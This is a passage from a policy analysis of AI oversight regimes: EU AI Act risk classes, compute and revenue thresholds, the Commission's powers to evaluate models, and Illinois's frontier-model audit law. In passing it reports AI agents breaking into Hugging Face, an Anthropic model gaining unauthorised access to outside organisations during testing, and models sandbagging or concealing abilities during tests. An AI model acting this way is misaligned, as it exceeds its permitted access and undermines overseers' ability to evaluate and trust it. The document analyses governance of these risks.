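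The Omnibus also extended several concessions for small and medium-sized enterprises to a new category, small mid-caps. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines these as larger companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The Commission estimated that the change would help another 8,250 companies. Small mid-caps can submit technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises can also simplify parts of their quality management.

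These concessions reduce paperwork without lowering the standard a system has to meet. But the paperwork is the first thing an examiner reads, and if a simplified form leaves out something important, the examiner has to spend more effort on tests or argue for deeper access sooner. The stakes may be no lower either, since a small company's hiring tool can reject as many people as a large company's.

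The AI Office gained sole responsibility for many AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. It also supervises AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep responsibility for systems in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and for some uses in finance, policing, border control and the courts. If the developer of a general-purpose model sold a hiring tool built on that model, the AI Office would supervise the developer, but a national authority would supervise an unrelated employer using the tool.

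For these systems, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority and some of its own. It can appoint outside experts and order companies to give access to their systems, explain them and preserve documents. Its inspectors can enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal offices. A company may decline a simple request for information, but if it ignores a formal decision, it risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models themselves come from separate articles.

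### Comparing the classes with the six factors

The Act's risk classes reflect the importance of the issues well. Legislators placed employment in Annex III, judging the importance of employment practices much as the committee behind Rule 26 did. In *Zubulake*, Judge Scheindlin treated the case as less important because discrimination claims are common, but a supervisor cannot do the same with a hiring case.

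But a system's risk class does not reflect the scale of the harm. A tool that one small employer uses to score 50 applicants a year is in the same class as one that scores millions. The Act has no equivalent to the amount in controversy, though the number of people affected would often be a reasonable substitute.

The parties' relative access to information has even less influence on the risk class. Most Annex III providers hold nearly all the evidence about their systems and carry out the only assessment before release. A system whose weights and training data anyone can download would go through the same procedure. After release, authorities can compensate for this imbalance by using Articles 74 and 77 to obtain the provider's files, but they may choose not to. A rejected applicant can complain to an authority but cannot use either article.

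Other provisions address unequal information between companies. A supplier and the provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. If a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one and becomes its provider, the original provider must supply documentation, known limitations and access for testing. The original provider is exempt from this second duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might therefore leave the new provider, and anyone who later examines the system, without the information they need.

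The AI Act's provisions on resources mainly favour small companies. The Act also requires the AI Office to have adequate resources and lets it recover the cost of its supervision from companies that break the rules. If an investigation finds nothing wrong, the AI Office bears the cost. In *Zubulake*, by contrast, the judge divided the cost according to the value of the search and the parties' means.

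The importance of particular evidence and the burden of providing it become relevant only when an examiner asks for something. The "limited to what is necessary" requirement and the last-resort rules call for much the same judgement as the fifth American factor. When the AI Office needs a national judge's permission for an inspection, the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask about the grounds for suspicion, the seriousness of the suspected infringement and the company's involvement, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. An American judge ruling on discovery has much more freedom to decide that the evidence isn't worth the burden of providing it.

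### Crude categories or predictable ones?

The main argument against fixed classes is that they include harmless systems and leave out dangerous ones. Legislators accepted the first point when they passed the Omnibus. They wrote that the old definition of a safety component risked extending the high-risk class "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". The new rules exclude AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience, if its failure would not endanger health or safety. A product also no longer counts as high-risk merely because an outside body must check it for radio interference.

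The other part of the criticism is harder to answer. A system with a harmful effect that nobody anticipated will not be on the list, and classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which its provider defines. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can amend it, but until it does, the system faces no high-risk checks. The duty to register exempt systems does not help, because it covers only systems whose uses are already listed.

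Defenders of fixed classes can reply that a company needs to know its duties while it is designing a system, before any dispute arises. A regulator would also struggle to calculate the likely harm of every hiring tool on the market. Case-by-case judgement is slow even for a single request, and the dispute over the sample of ChatGPT logs took about 20 months to settle. If each provider could argue that its system was less important than others in its category, the companies with the most lawyers would probably benefit most.

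This defence is sound in principle, but it relies on the Act's classes being more predictable than they have been. The European Parliament and Council conceded that the old definition of a safety component was too unclear for providers to tell whether it covered them. The European Commission was supposed to publish classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft open for comment in July. Parliament and Council also described the compliance burden as "heavier than expected", though they attributed this to late standards and supervisory arrangements, not to the use of risk classes.

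Fixed classes are better suited to deciding which companies must keep records than to deciding how deeply an examiner should look. The Act partly reflects this by making the deeper stages of access depend on whether they are judged necessary in each case. But it lacks a reliable way to start an outside examination of a system that its own provider has approved. The Commission could require assessment by notified bodies for more Annex III uses, but it would have to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

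Market surveillance authorities could do something similar on a smaller scale without new legislation. Article 74 does not require them to suspect a violation before they ask for documentation and data, so they have some of the freedom that the U.S. Supreme Court gave American agencies in *Morton Salt*. Once the high-risk duties apply, an authority could review a few randomly selected self-assessed hiring tools each year, and providers could no longer assume that nobody else would read their assessments.

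## Compute and revenue thresholds as triggers for scrutiny

A general-purpose AI model can summarise a contract, write malicious code or rank job applicants, so legislators can't classify it by purpose as they do hiring tools. Instead, they look at how much computation was used to train it, and some American states also look at the developer's revenue. A company can work out both figures before anyone tests the model.

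### Why legislators count arithmetic

A developer has to reserve chips for a large training run well in advance, so it can tell before training ends whether a model will cross a compute threshold, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* points out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a threshold can trigger an audit before the run begins. Until recently, governments learned about a new cutting-edge model only when its developer announced it or chose to notify them.

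Compute has also tracked capability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls it a useful proxy because it is linked to benchmark scores. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, says the volume of training data would be a worse guide because quality matters more than quantity.

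A standard estimate of the compute *C* needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training run. When the model processes a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as much, or 4 FLOP. For two models trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate gives:

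- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 400 billion parameters: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The smaller model is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the larger one is between that and the American threshold of 10²⁶. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* should include only the parameters used.

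Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. In an example from *Thomson* (2026), which describes further training of existing models, 16 chips running for 10,674 seconds at 30% of a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second perform about 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The achieved share is the least certain of these numbers. For the larger Thomson model, using separate shares for each stage of training gave a total 2.2 times as high as assuming 30% throughout. This made no legal difference because the total was only 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, but it could decide which rules apply to a model close to 10²⁵ FLOP.

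### Where the lines are

The EU uses two training-compute thresholds. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson on the lower one, 10²³ FLOP. Exceeding it indicates that a model is general-purpose if the model can also generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

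The American figure of 10²⁶ appeared in a 2023 presidential order, since revoked, and then in state laws, first California's SB 53 and later laws in New York and Illinois. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the three laws as nearly identical.

| Category | Training compute | Developer's annual revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
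| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10²³ FLOP (indication only) | Any | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| EU, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | Any | The duties above, plus risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| US states, frontier developer | Above 10²⁶ operations | Any | Basic transparency and incident reports |
| US states, large frontier developer | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above $500 million | The duties above, plus a published safety framework; outside audits in Illinois from 2028 |

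A provider can rebut the EU presumption. Under *Article 52*, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue in the notification that the model should not count as a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

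The compute thresholds also count later training. The EU measures the cumulative compute used to train a model, and the Commission treats successive stages of development as one model. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 53 counts compute from initial training and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) counts the same stages. Both texts also include "other material modifications" that a developer makes to an earlier model.

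Under the Illinois text, if an unrelated company modifies a frontier model, the original developer is not responsible for the new version. The company that modified it becomes a frontier developer if it meets the definition for that version. It is less clear whether the compute used in the original training counts towards that company's total. If it does, a small firm could become a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning a very large published model, but if it doesn't, the firm could make substantial changes without taking on any of these duties.

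### Stakes, resources and the missing factor

Of the six factors in American discovery, training compute most closely corresponds to the importance of the issues. It roughly indicates the worst harm a model might do, but not who uses the model or for what. The Illinois text addresses catastrophes, defined as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A small model that wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants would fall far below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, however much those decisions mattered to the applicants.

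Revenue is a proxy for a company's resources. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million after opponents objected to the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The higher threshold protects smaller firms from the cost of compliance, but a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers would also avoid the heavier duties. The Illinois text counts the revenue of affiliates, so a rich parent company cannot avoid those duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

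Neither compute nor revenue measures the parties' relative access to information. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o each took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a compute threshold would treat them the same. Yet anyone with enough hardware can download and inspect Llama's weights, while only OpenAI can inspect GPT-4o's.

The EU takes openness into account for less powerful models. A provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for authorities and other companies. Models that pose systemic risk don't get this exemption. The Commission is concerned that safeguards are easier to remove from an openly released model and that some duties are harder to carry out after release. Those are good reasons to keep the risk duties, but they don't explain why outsiders would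 need the same documents for an open model as for a closed one.

### More models above each line

As developers build larger models, the thresholds steadily cover more of them. Outside estimates differ in date and coverage, but they show how much the choice of threshold matters.

| Line | Estimated number above it | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | At least 201 models, and possibly 126 more | July 2025 |
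| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 models, and possibly 22 more | Mid-2025 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 30 models by the start of 2027 | Forecast from May 2025 |

The 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP came from 12 developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI did not count fine-tuned versions separately, and its list ends in mid-2025, so the present total is higher. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross the EU threshold in the coming months.

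The number of companies with models above 10²⁵ FLOP is harder to establish. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that the European Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The Commission did not publish the full list, and some recipients may be below the threshold.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. It also wrongly describes the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as several orders of magnitude beyond current training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

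Epoch AI's forecast of 30 models by the start of 2027 is the middle of three scenarios, with the others giving about 10 and 80. The middle scenario has 235 models above the threshold by 2030, mainly because it assumes that the largest training run will keep growing by a factor of 4.6 each year. At that rate, the largest run grows tenfold in log 10 / log 4.6 ≈ 1.5 years. Raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would therefore offset only about 18 months of growth.

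The Commission can change the compute threshold without new legislation, and it has been under pressure to do so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that listed reviewing the threshold as a priority for the year and treated the criteria for systemic risk as less urgent.

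By April 2026, however, the Commission had not committed to an update. In September, after the summer's amendments to the Act, the copy of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still listed the threshold as 10²⁵. A higher threshold would spare some companies, but it would still miss dangerous models that are already below the current one. The Commission has made the criteria meant to catch those models less urgent.

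### Capability that training compute misses

Developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same amount of training compute. Epoch AI saw this when it estimated models' training compute from their benchmark scores. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI's estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which means a model below the EU threshold performed like a typical model above it. For another model, trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same method gave an estimate of 2.0 × 10²⁵.

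Distillation widens this gap. A developer trains a smaller model on a large model's answers, and the smaller model can acquire some of the large one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The Illinois definition covers the compute used for a model's original training and later modifications but doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names distillation, greater efficiency and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine compute thresholds. The compute used for reinforcement learning does count, but the technique may add a great deal of ability for relatively little compute.

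A model can also use more compute when it answers a question, by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by producing hundreds of answers and selecting the best. This extra compute doesn't count as training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or samples repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, but they would put the second model at a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, are probably below that threshold.

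The compute used for answers can be very large. Producing a token takes about 2*N* FLOP, a third of what it takes to train on one, so a model has used as much compute in answering as in training once it has produced about 3*D* tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the example, that is 45 trillion tokens. The expense limits how many people can use large amounts of compute for answers, though someone planning a cyberattack might need only one good answer.

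The EU rules can also miss a model above the threshold if its developer has not released it. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu sees this as a gap, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing at OpenAI. The Commission says some duties apply during development if the developer intends to release the model. A model that a company plans to use only for internal research is therefore harder to regulate under the Act than one it plans to release.

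### Staying below a line

With a fixed compute threshold, developers know exactly how much training they can do before new duties apply. A developer could train a 70-billion-parameter model on nearly 24 trillion tokens before reaching 10²⁵ FLOP. It might prefer to stop there and improve the model by distillation or longer reasoning. The revenue threshold probably creates a weaker incentive to stay below it, since few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework.

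*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that developers could also divide training between places with different reporting rules. It found no independent technical mechanism in existing rules for checking that reported compute is accurate or that a company has disclosed every relevant run. The revoked American order partly addressed this by requiring cloud companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. A regulator could learn from such a report that someone was able to train a frontier model, but not whether anyone had done so.

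Outsiders can estimate training compute, but often not precisely enough to settle whether a model near a threshold crosses it. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Inflection, an American developer, said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Epoch AI nevertheless listed the model at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model reported to have used that much.

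A compute figure is hard to dispute only for someone who has the training records, so this supposedly objective trigger is subject to the same information asymmetry that makes outside scrutiny necessary. California's legislators seem to have recognized the problem. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists external verifiability among the points the department must consider.

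### A first filter and its alternatives

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. *Beyond Training* concludes that a threshold is still a useful pre-screen for potentially powerful models but cannot govern what happens after training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* emphasises that the burden on industry is low, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because the number of such models is growing quickly.

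A first filter should flag some harmless models rather than miss dangerous ones, because reviewers can clear the harmless ones at the next stage. The EU's scheme partly works this way. Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold, although it first has to find out about them. The American rules are more rigid. California's legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered, so a dangerous model below the threshold stays outside the law until the legislature acts.

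But when a model crosses the EU threshold, its provider takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties, rather than just facing a closer examination, unless it can rebut the presumption. This makes a false alarm expensive and gives companies and governments a reason to press for a higher threshold, which would make the filter worse at catching dangerous models. A low threshold that triggered only a short test would better fit the argument for using thresholds as a filter.

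Some critics would change what regulators measure. CERRE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, objects that relying on a single number departs from technological neutrality, the principle that rules should not depend on how engineers achieve a result. The industry submission in the German register accepts compute "for now" but proposes giving companies the option of a capability test. It concedes that existing benchmarks offer little legal certainty, because models soon reach the top scores and there are no standard methods. Models can also score below their actual abilities, as the sandbagging experiment showed, and examiners need access to the model to run the test. Capability is therefore more useful for deciding how deeply to examine a model than which models to examine first.

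Regulating companies rather than individual models would avoid some of these problems. If the duties covered everything a leading developer builds, they would include unreleased models and apply whether an ability came from training, distillation or longer reasoning. The state laws are only partly company-based, because even a company with revenue above $500 million has no duties until it trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A purely company-based rule would miss a small firm that made a dangerous model cheaply, so it would still need a model-based test as a backstop. *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats which companies to cover as a question California still has to settle as it puts SB 53 into practice.

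A more modest option is to keep the compute threshold and maintain it better. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes regular reviews of the threshold and notification when a developer commits resources to a training run. Regular reviews would help with the growing number of models, and earlier notice would give examiners time to prepare. Neither would catch a distilled model whose training compute stays well below the threshold.

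Another study for the Joint Research Centre proposes adding a model's reach to the assessment of systemic risk. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, this could bring more providers under regulation and would require officials with expertise in harms such as bias and misinformation. Reach is a weak indicator of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but it would account for the number of people who might be affected, which the compute and revenue thresholds and the EU's risk classes leave out.

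## Inspection powers and audits for the largest models

A compute threshold identifies the developers that deserve attention, but someone still has to examine their models. In the EU, the European Commission can do this itself and can demand access to a model's weights. Illinois instead requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The Commission can see far more than an Illinois auditor is likely to, but it doesn't have to inspect any model, while the Illinois audits will take place whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

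### From an expert warning to a fine

Articles 90 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act set out the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can prompt a case by issuing a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground could cover a powerful model below the compute threshold. The AI Office can act without an alert, and it can decide not to act on one.

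Before demanding anything, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, a dialogue before an evaluation can cover the developer's internal tests, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. In an online FAQ, the European Commission describes a less formal version, "technical compliance dialogues", as the AI Office's first choice for assessing compliance. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says the office may turn to its formal powers if these dialogues don't resolve its concerns.

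The Commission's first formal power is to request the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants and the deadline. At this stage the Commission sees only what the company writes or hands over, although a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

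An evaluation gives the examiner direct access to the model. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without having to show that the information it requested was insufficient. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

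The second route matters when a company gives false answers that an examiner can't detect from the outputs alone. For the most powerful models, the AI Office doesn't have to prove that less intrusive methods have failed.

If the AI Office finds a breach or a serious risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a developer can also settle by offering commitments during a dialogue. The Commission can then make them binding and take no further action, much as it does in competition cases.

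Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that ignores an information request or refuses access to its model. Christoph gives a lower limit for refusals, 1% or €7.5 million, but that figure comes from Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities and notified bodies. If the maximum fine for refusing access were lower than the one for the breach itself, a company with something serious to hide might prefer to refuse.

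### What the Commission can ask to see

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so that a company cannot comply by providing a connection too slow for serious testing.

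The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It can extend to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The examiner may also inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. With an AI agent, the examiner might alter the information the agent is working from to see whether its behaviour changes.

The regulation also allows the Commission to request "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", so it can ask for whatever the company's own safety researchers use. This provision addresses unequal access to information more directly than most other rules on AI scrutiny. It is also a more useful standard than a label such as grey-box or white-box, because an outsider often doesn't know which internal tools exist.

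The Commission can also tell the developer to disable logging of the examiner's activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions might prepare its model for them or start building a defence before the examiner had finished. But companies also use logs to detect theft and misuse. Without them, a developer would find it harder to challenge the examiner's account of how its model behaved or to trace a leak of confidential material.

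Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the developer can obtain redacted versions of every document the findings mention and has at least 21 days to respond. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can see the unredacted file under confidentiality terms, except for the Commission's internal documents and material whose disclosure would be particularly harmful. If test records count as internal documents, it could be harder for the developer to check a disputed result.

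The regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's last-resort rule for the source code of high-risk systems, so the AI Office doesn't have to try an API before asking for weights. The access it requests only has to suit the purpose and cover what is necessary to achieve it. This requirement resembles the fifth American factor, the importance of the evidence in resolving the issues. The regulation contains no test that weighs the company's burden against the likely benefit, but the Commission must consider all the interests concerned when it sets deadlines and can extend them on a reasoned request.

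The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. In judging their independence, it has to consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with the examined company or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but can't choose one. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to evaluate the most advanced models as thin, so a strict view of independence could leave the Commission with very few candidates.

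In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These include keeping a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act. This is much faster than a fine, but much of the evidence needed to justify it would probably have to come from the developer.

### Requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and others

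The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

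Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports, citing a Commission spokesperson, that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

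In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and reports that it was assessing the replies. By that account, the Commission had not yet used its power to inspect either company's models.

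Lawyers have questioned whether it could do so in these cases, because the AI Act has an exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urge the EU to go beyond information requests. Uuk summarises their argument that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing use and test results. They want the Commission to be ready to use every measure from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

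The AI Office may lack the staff to evaluate models often. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, recommending that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An evaluation takes more work from the examiner than an information request, which the company mostly handles. The office might therefore stop at written answers for lack of staff, even when an evaluation would reveal more.

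### How the EU courts would review a demand

Competition law is the best guide to how judges would treat a disputed request, because the Commission has long used similar powers against suspected cartels and monopolies. The courts ask whether the requested information was necessary. They consider it necessary if the Commission could reasonably suppose, at the time of the request, that it would help determine whether the suspected infringement had occurred.

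The Commission must also explain why it is requesting information. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), a cement company challenged the Commission's very long and detailed set of questions about a suspected cartel. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the request because the Commission's reasons were too brief, vague and general. More than two years after its first inspections, the Commission should have been able to describe its suspicions more precisely. An equally long questionnaire might have been upheld if the Commission had explained it better.

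Meta's dispute with the Commission shows how broad a well-explained request can be. In 2020, while investigating whether Meta had abused a dominant position, the Commission demanded every document that three managers had handled and that contained certain phrases. The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023) reports that the phrases included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", and that refusing could have cost Meta €8 million a day. Phrases that common will turn up many irrelevant documents.

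The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, rejected Meta's challenge in 2023. It found that Meta had failed to show the demand went beyond what was necessary, as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *EU court rejects Meta challenge against EU antitrust requests for information*. Documents containing sensitive personal data went into a virtual data room, where Commission staff could inspect them with Meta's lawyers present. The court considered this sufficient protection. Meta said it had handed over more than a million documents since 2019.

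According to the summary of its appeal on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, Meta objected that the General Court had declined to assess whether the whole request was necessary. The court had looked only at the search terms Meta specifically challenged. Meta also argued that the Commission should have to provide the same safeguards for information requests as for inspections of a company's premises.

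On 26 February 2026, Advocate General Rantos, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended rejecting Meta's arguments (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the judges. MLex's *Meta should lose appeals against information requests, EU court opinion says* (2026) quotes his view that the Commission has "broad powers of investigation" and "a margin of discretion".

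If the courts apply the same reasoning to AI, a developer would struggle to block a request for weights merely because it was burdensome or most of the material proved useless. Its best argument would often be that the Commission had not explained what the weights would add. A decision that referred only to "assessing compliance" would be vulnerable to that argument, but it would be much safer if it explained that the examiner needed to check whether a model was concealing abilities during tests.

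The comparison is limited because the Commission investigates a suspected infringement in a competition case, whereas it can send a request under the AI Act simply to check compliance. The courts might accept less specific reasons for a routine check. They might also demand stronger reasons for weights than for e-mails, since a leak of the weights would give away the whole model. Either way, the courts' answer could come too late to be much use. Almost six years after the Commission's demand, Meta's appeal had only reached the stage of an adviser's opinion, and few AI models stay in use that long.

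### The auditor in Illinois

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the most advanced AI developers. The governor signed the law in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation of AI developers. California's and New York's laws on frontier models have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

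The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor annually from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after the developer first qualifies as one, if that is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year, so an auditor that wants to keep the client still has a reason to be lenient.

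The audit covers the developer's compliance with one section of the Act, not the safety of its models. That section requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer chooses most of the commitments in the framework, so the auditor has very little to check if the developer writes in generalities rather than committing to detailed tests before every release.

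Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, which could discourage developers from making ambitious promises in it. The Act partly limits this problem by requiring developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. More exact standards would give auditors something firmer to compare the framework with.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The Act doesn't mention weights, queries to the model or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that it needs some of these, for example to confirm the reported result of a safety test, but the developer could reply that "materials" means documents and that the test records are enough.

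The developer can also impose security conditions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to work on its premises, restrict note-taking, and stop the auditor from copying or keeping materials. These precautions are reasonable for documents that describe how to disable a model's safeguards. If they applied to all materials, they would make it hard for the auditor to compare thousands of log entries or check a finding a month later. The EU regulation prohibits constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", but the Illinois text has no such explicit limit.

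The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the Act's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and explain what kinds of information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself but must describe and justify them as far as confidentiality allows. It must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

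State officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions in that version too. Another provision exempts any unredacted copy held by the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, though the Act doesn't explain how. This is odd for a government that wants to know about catastrophic risks, because developers may most want to redact the passages that officials most need to read.

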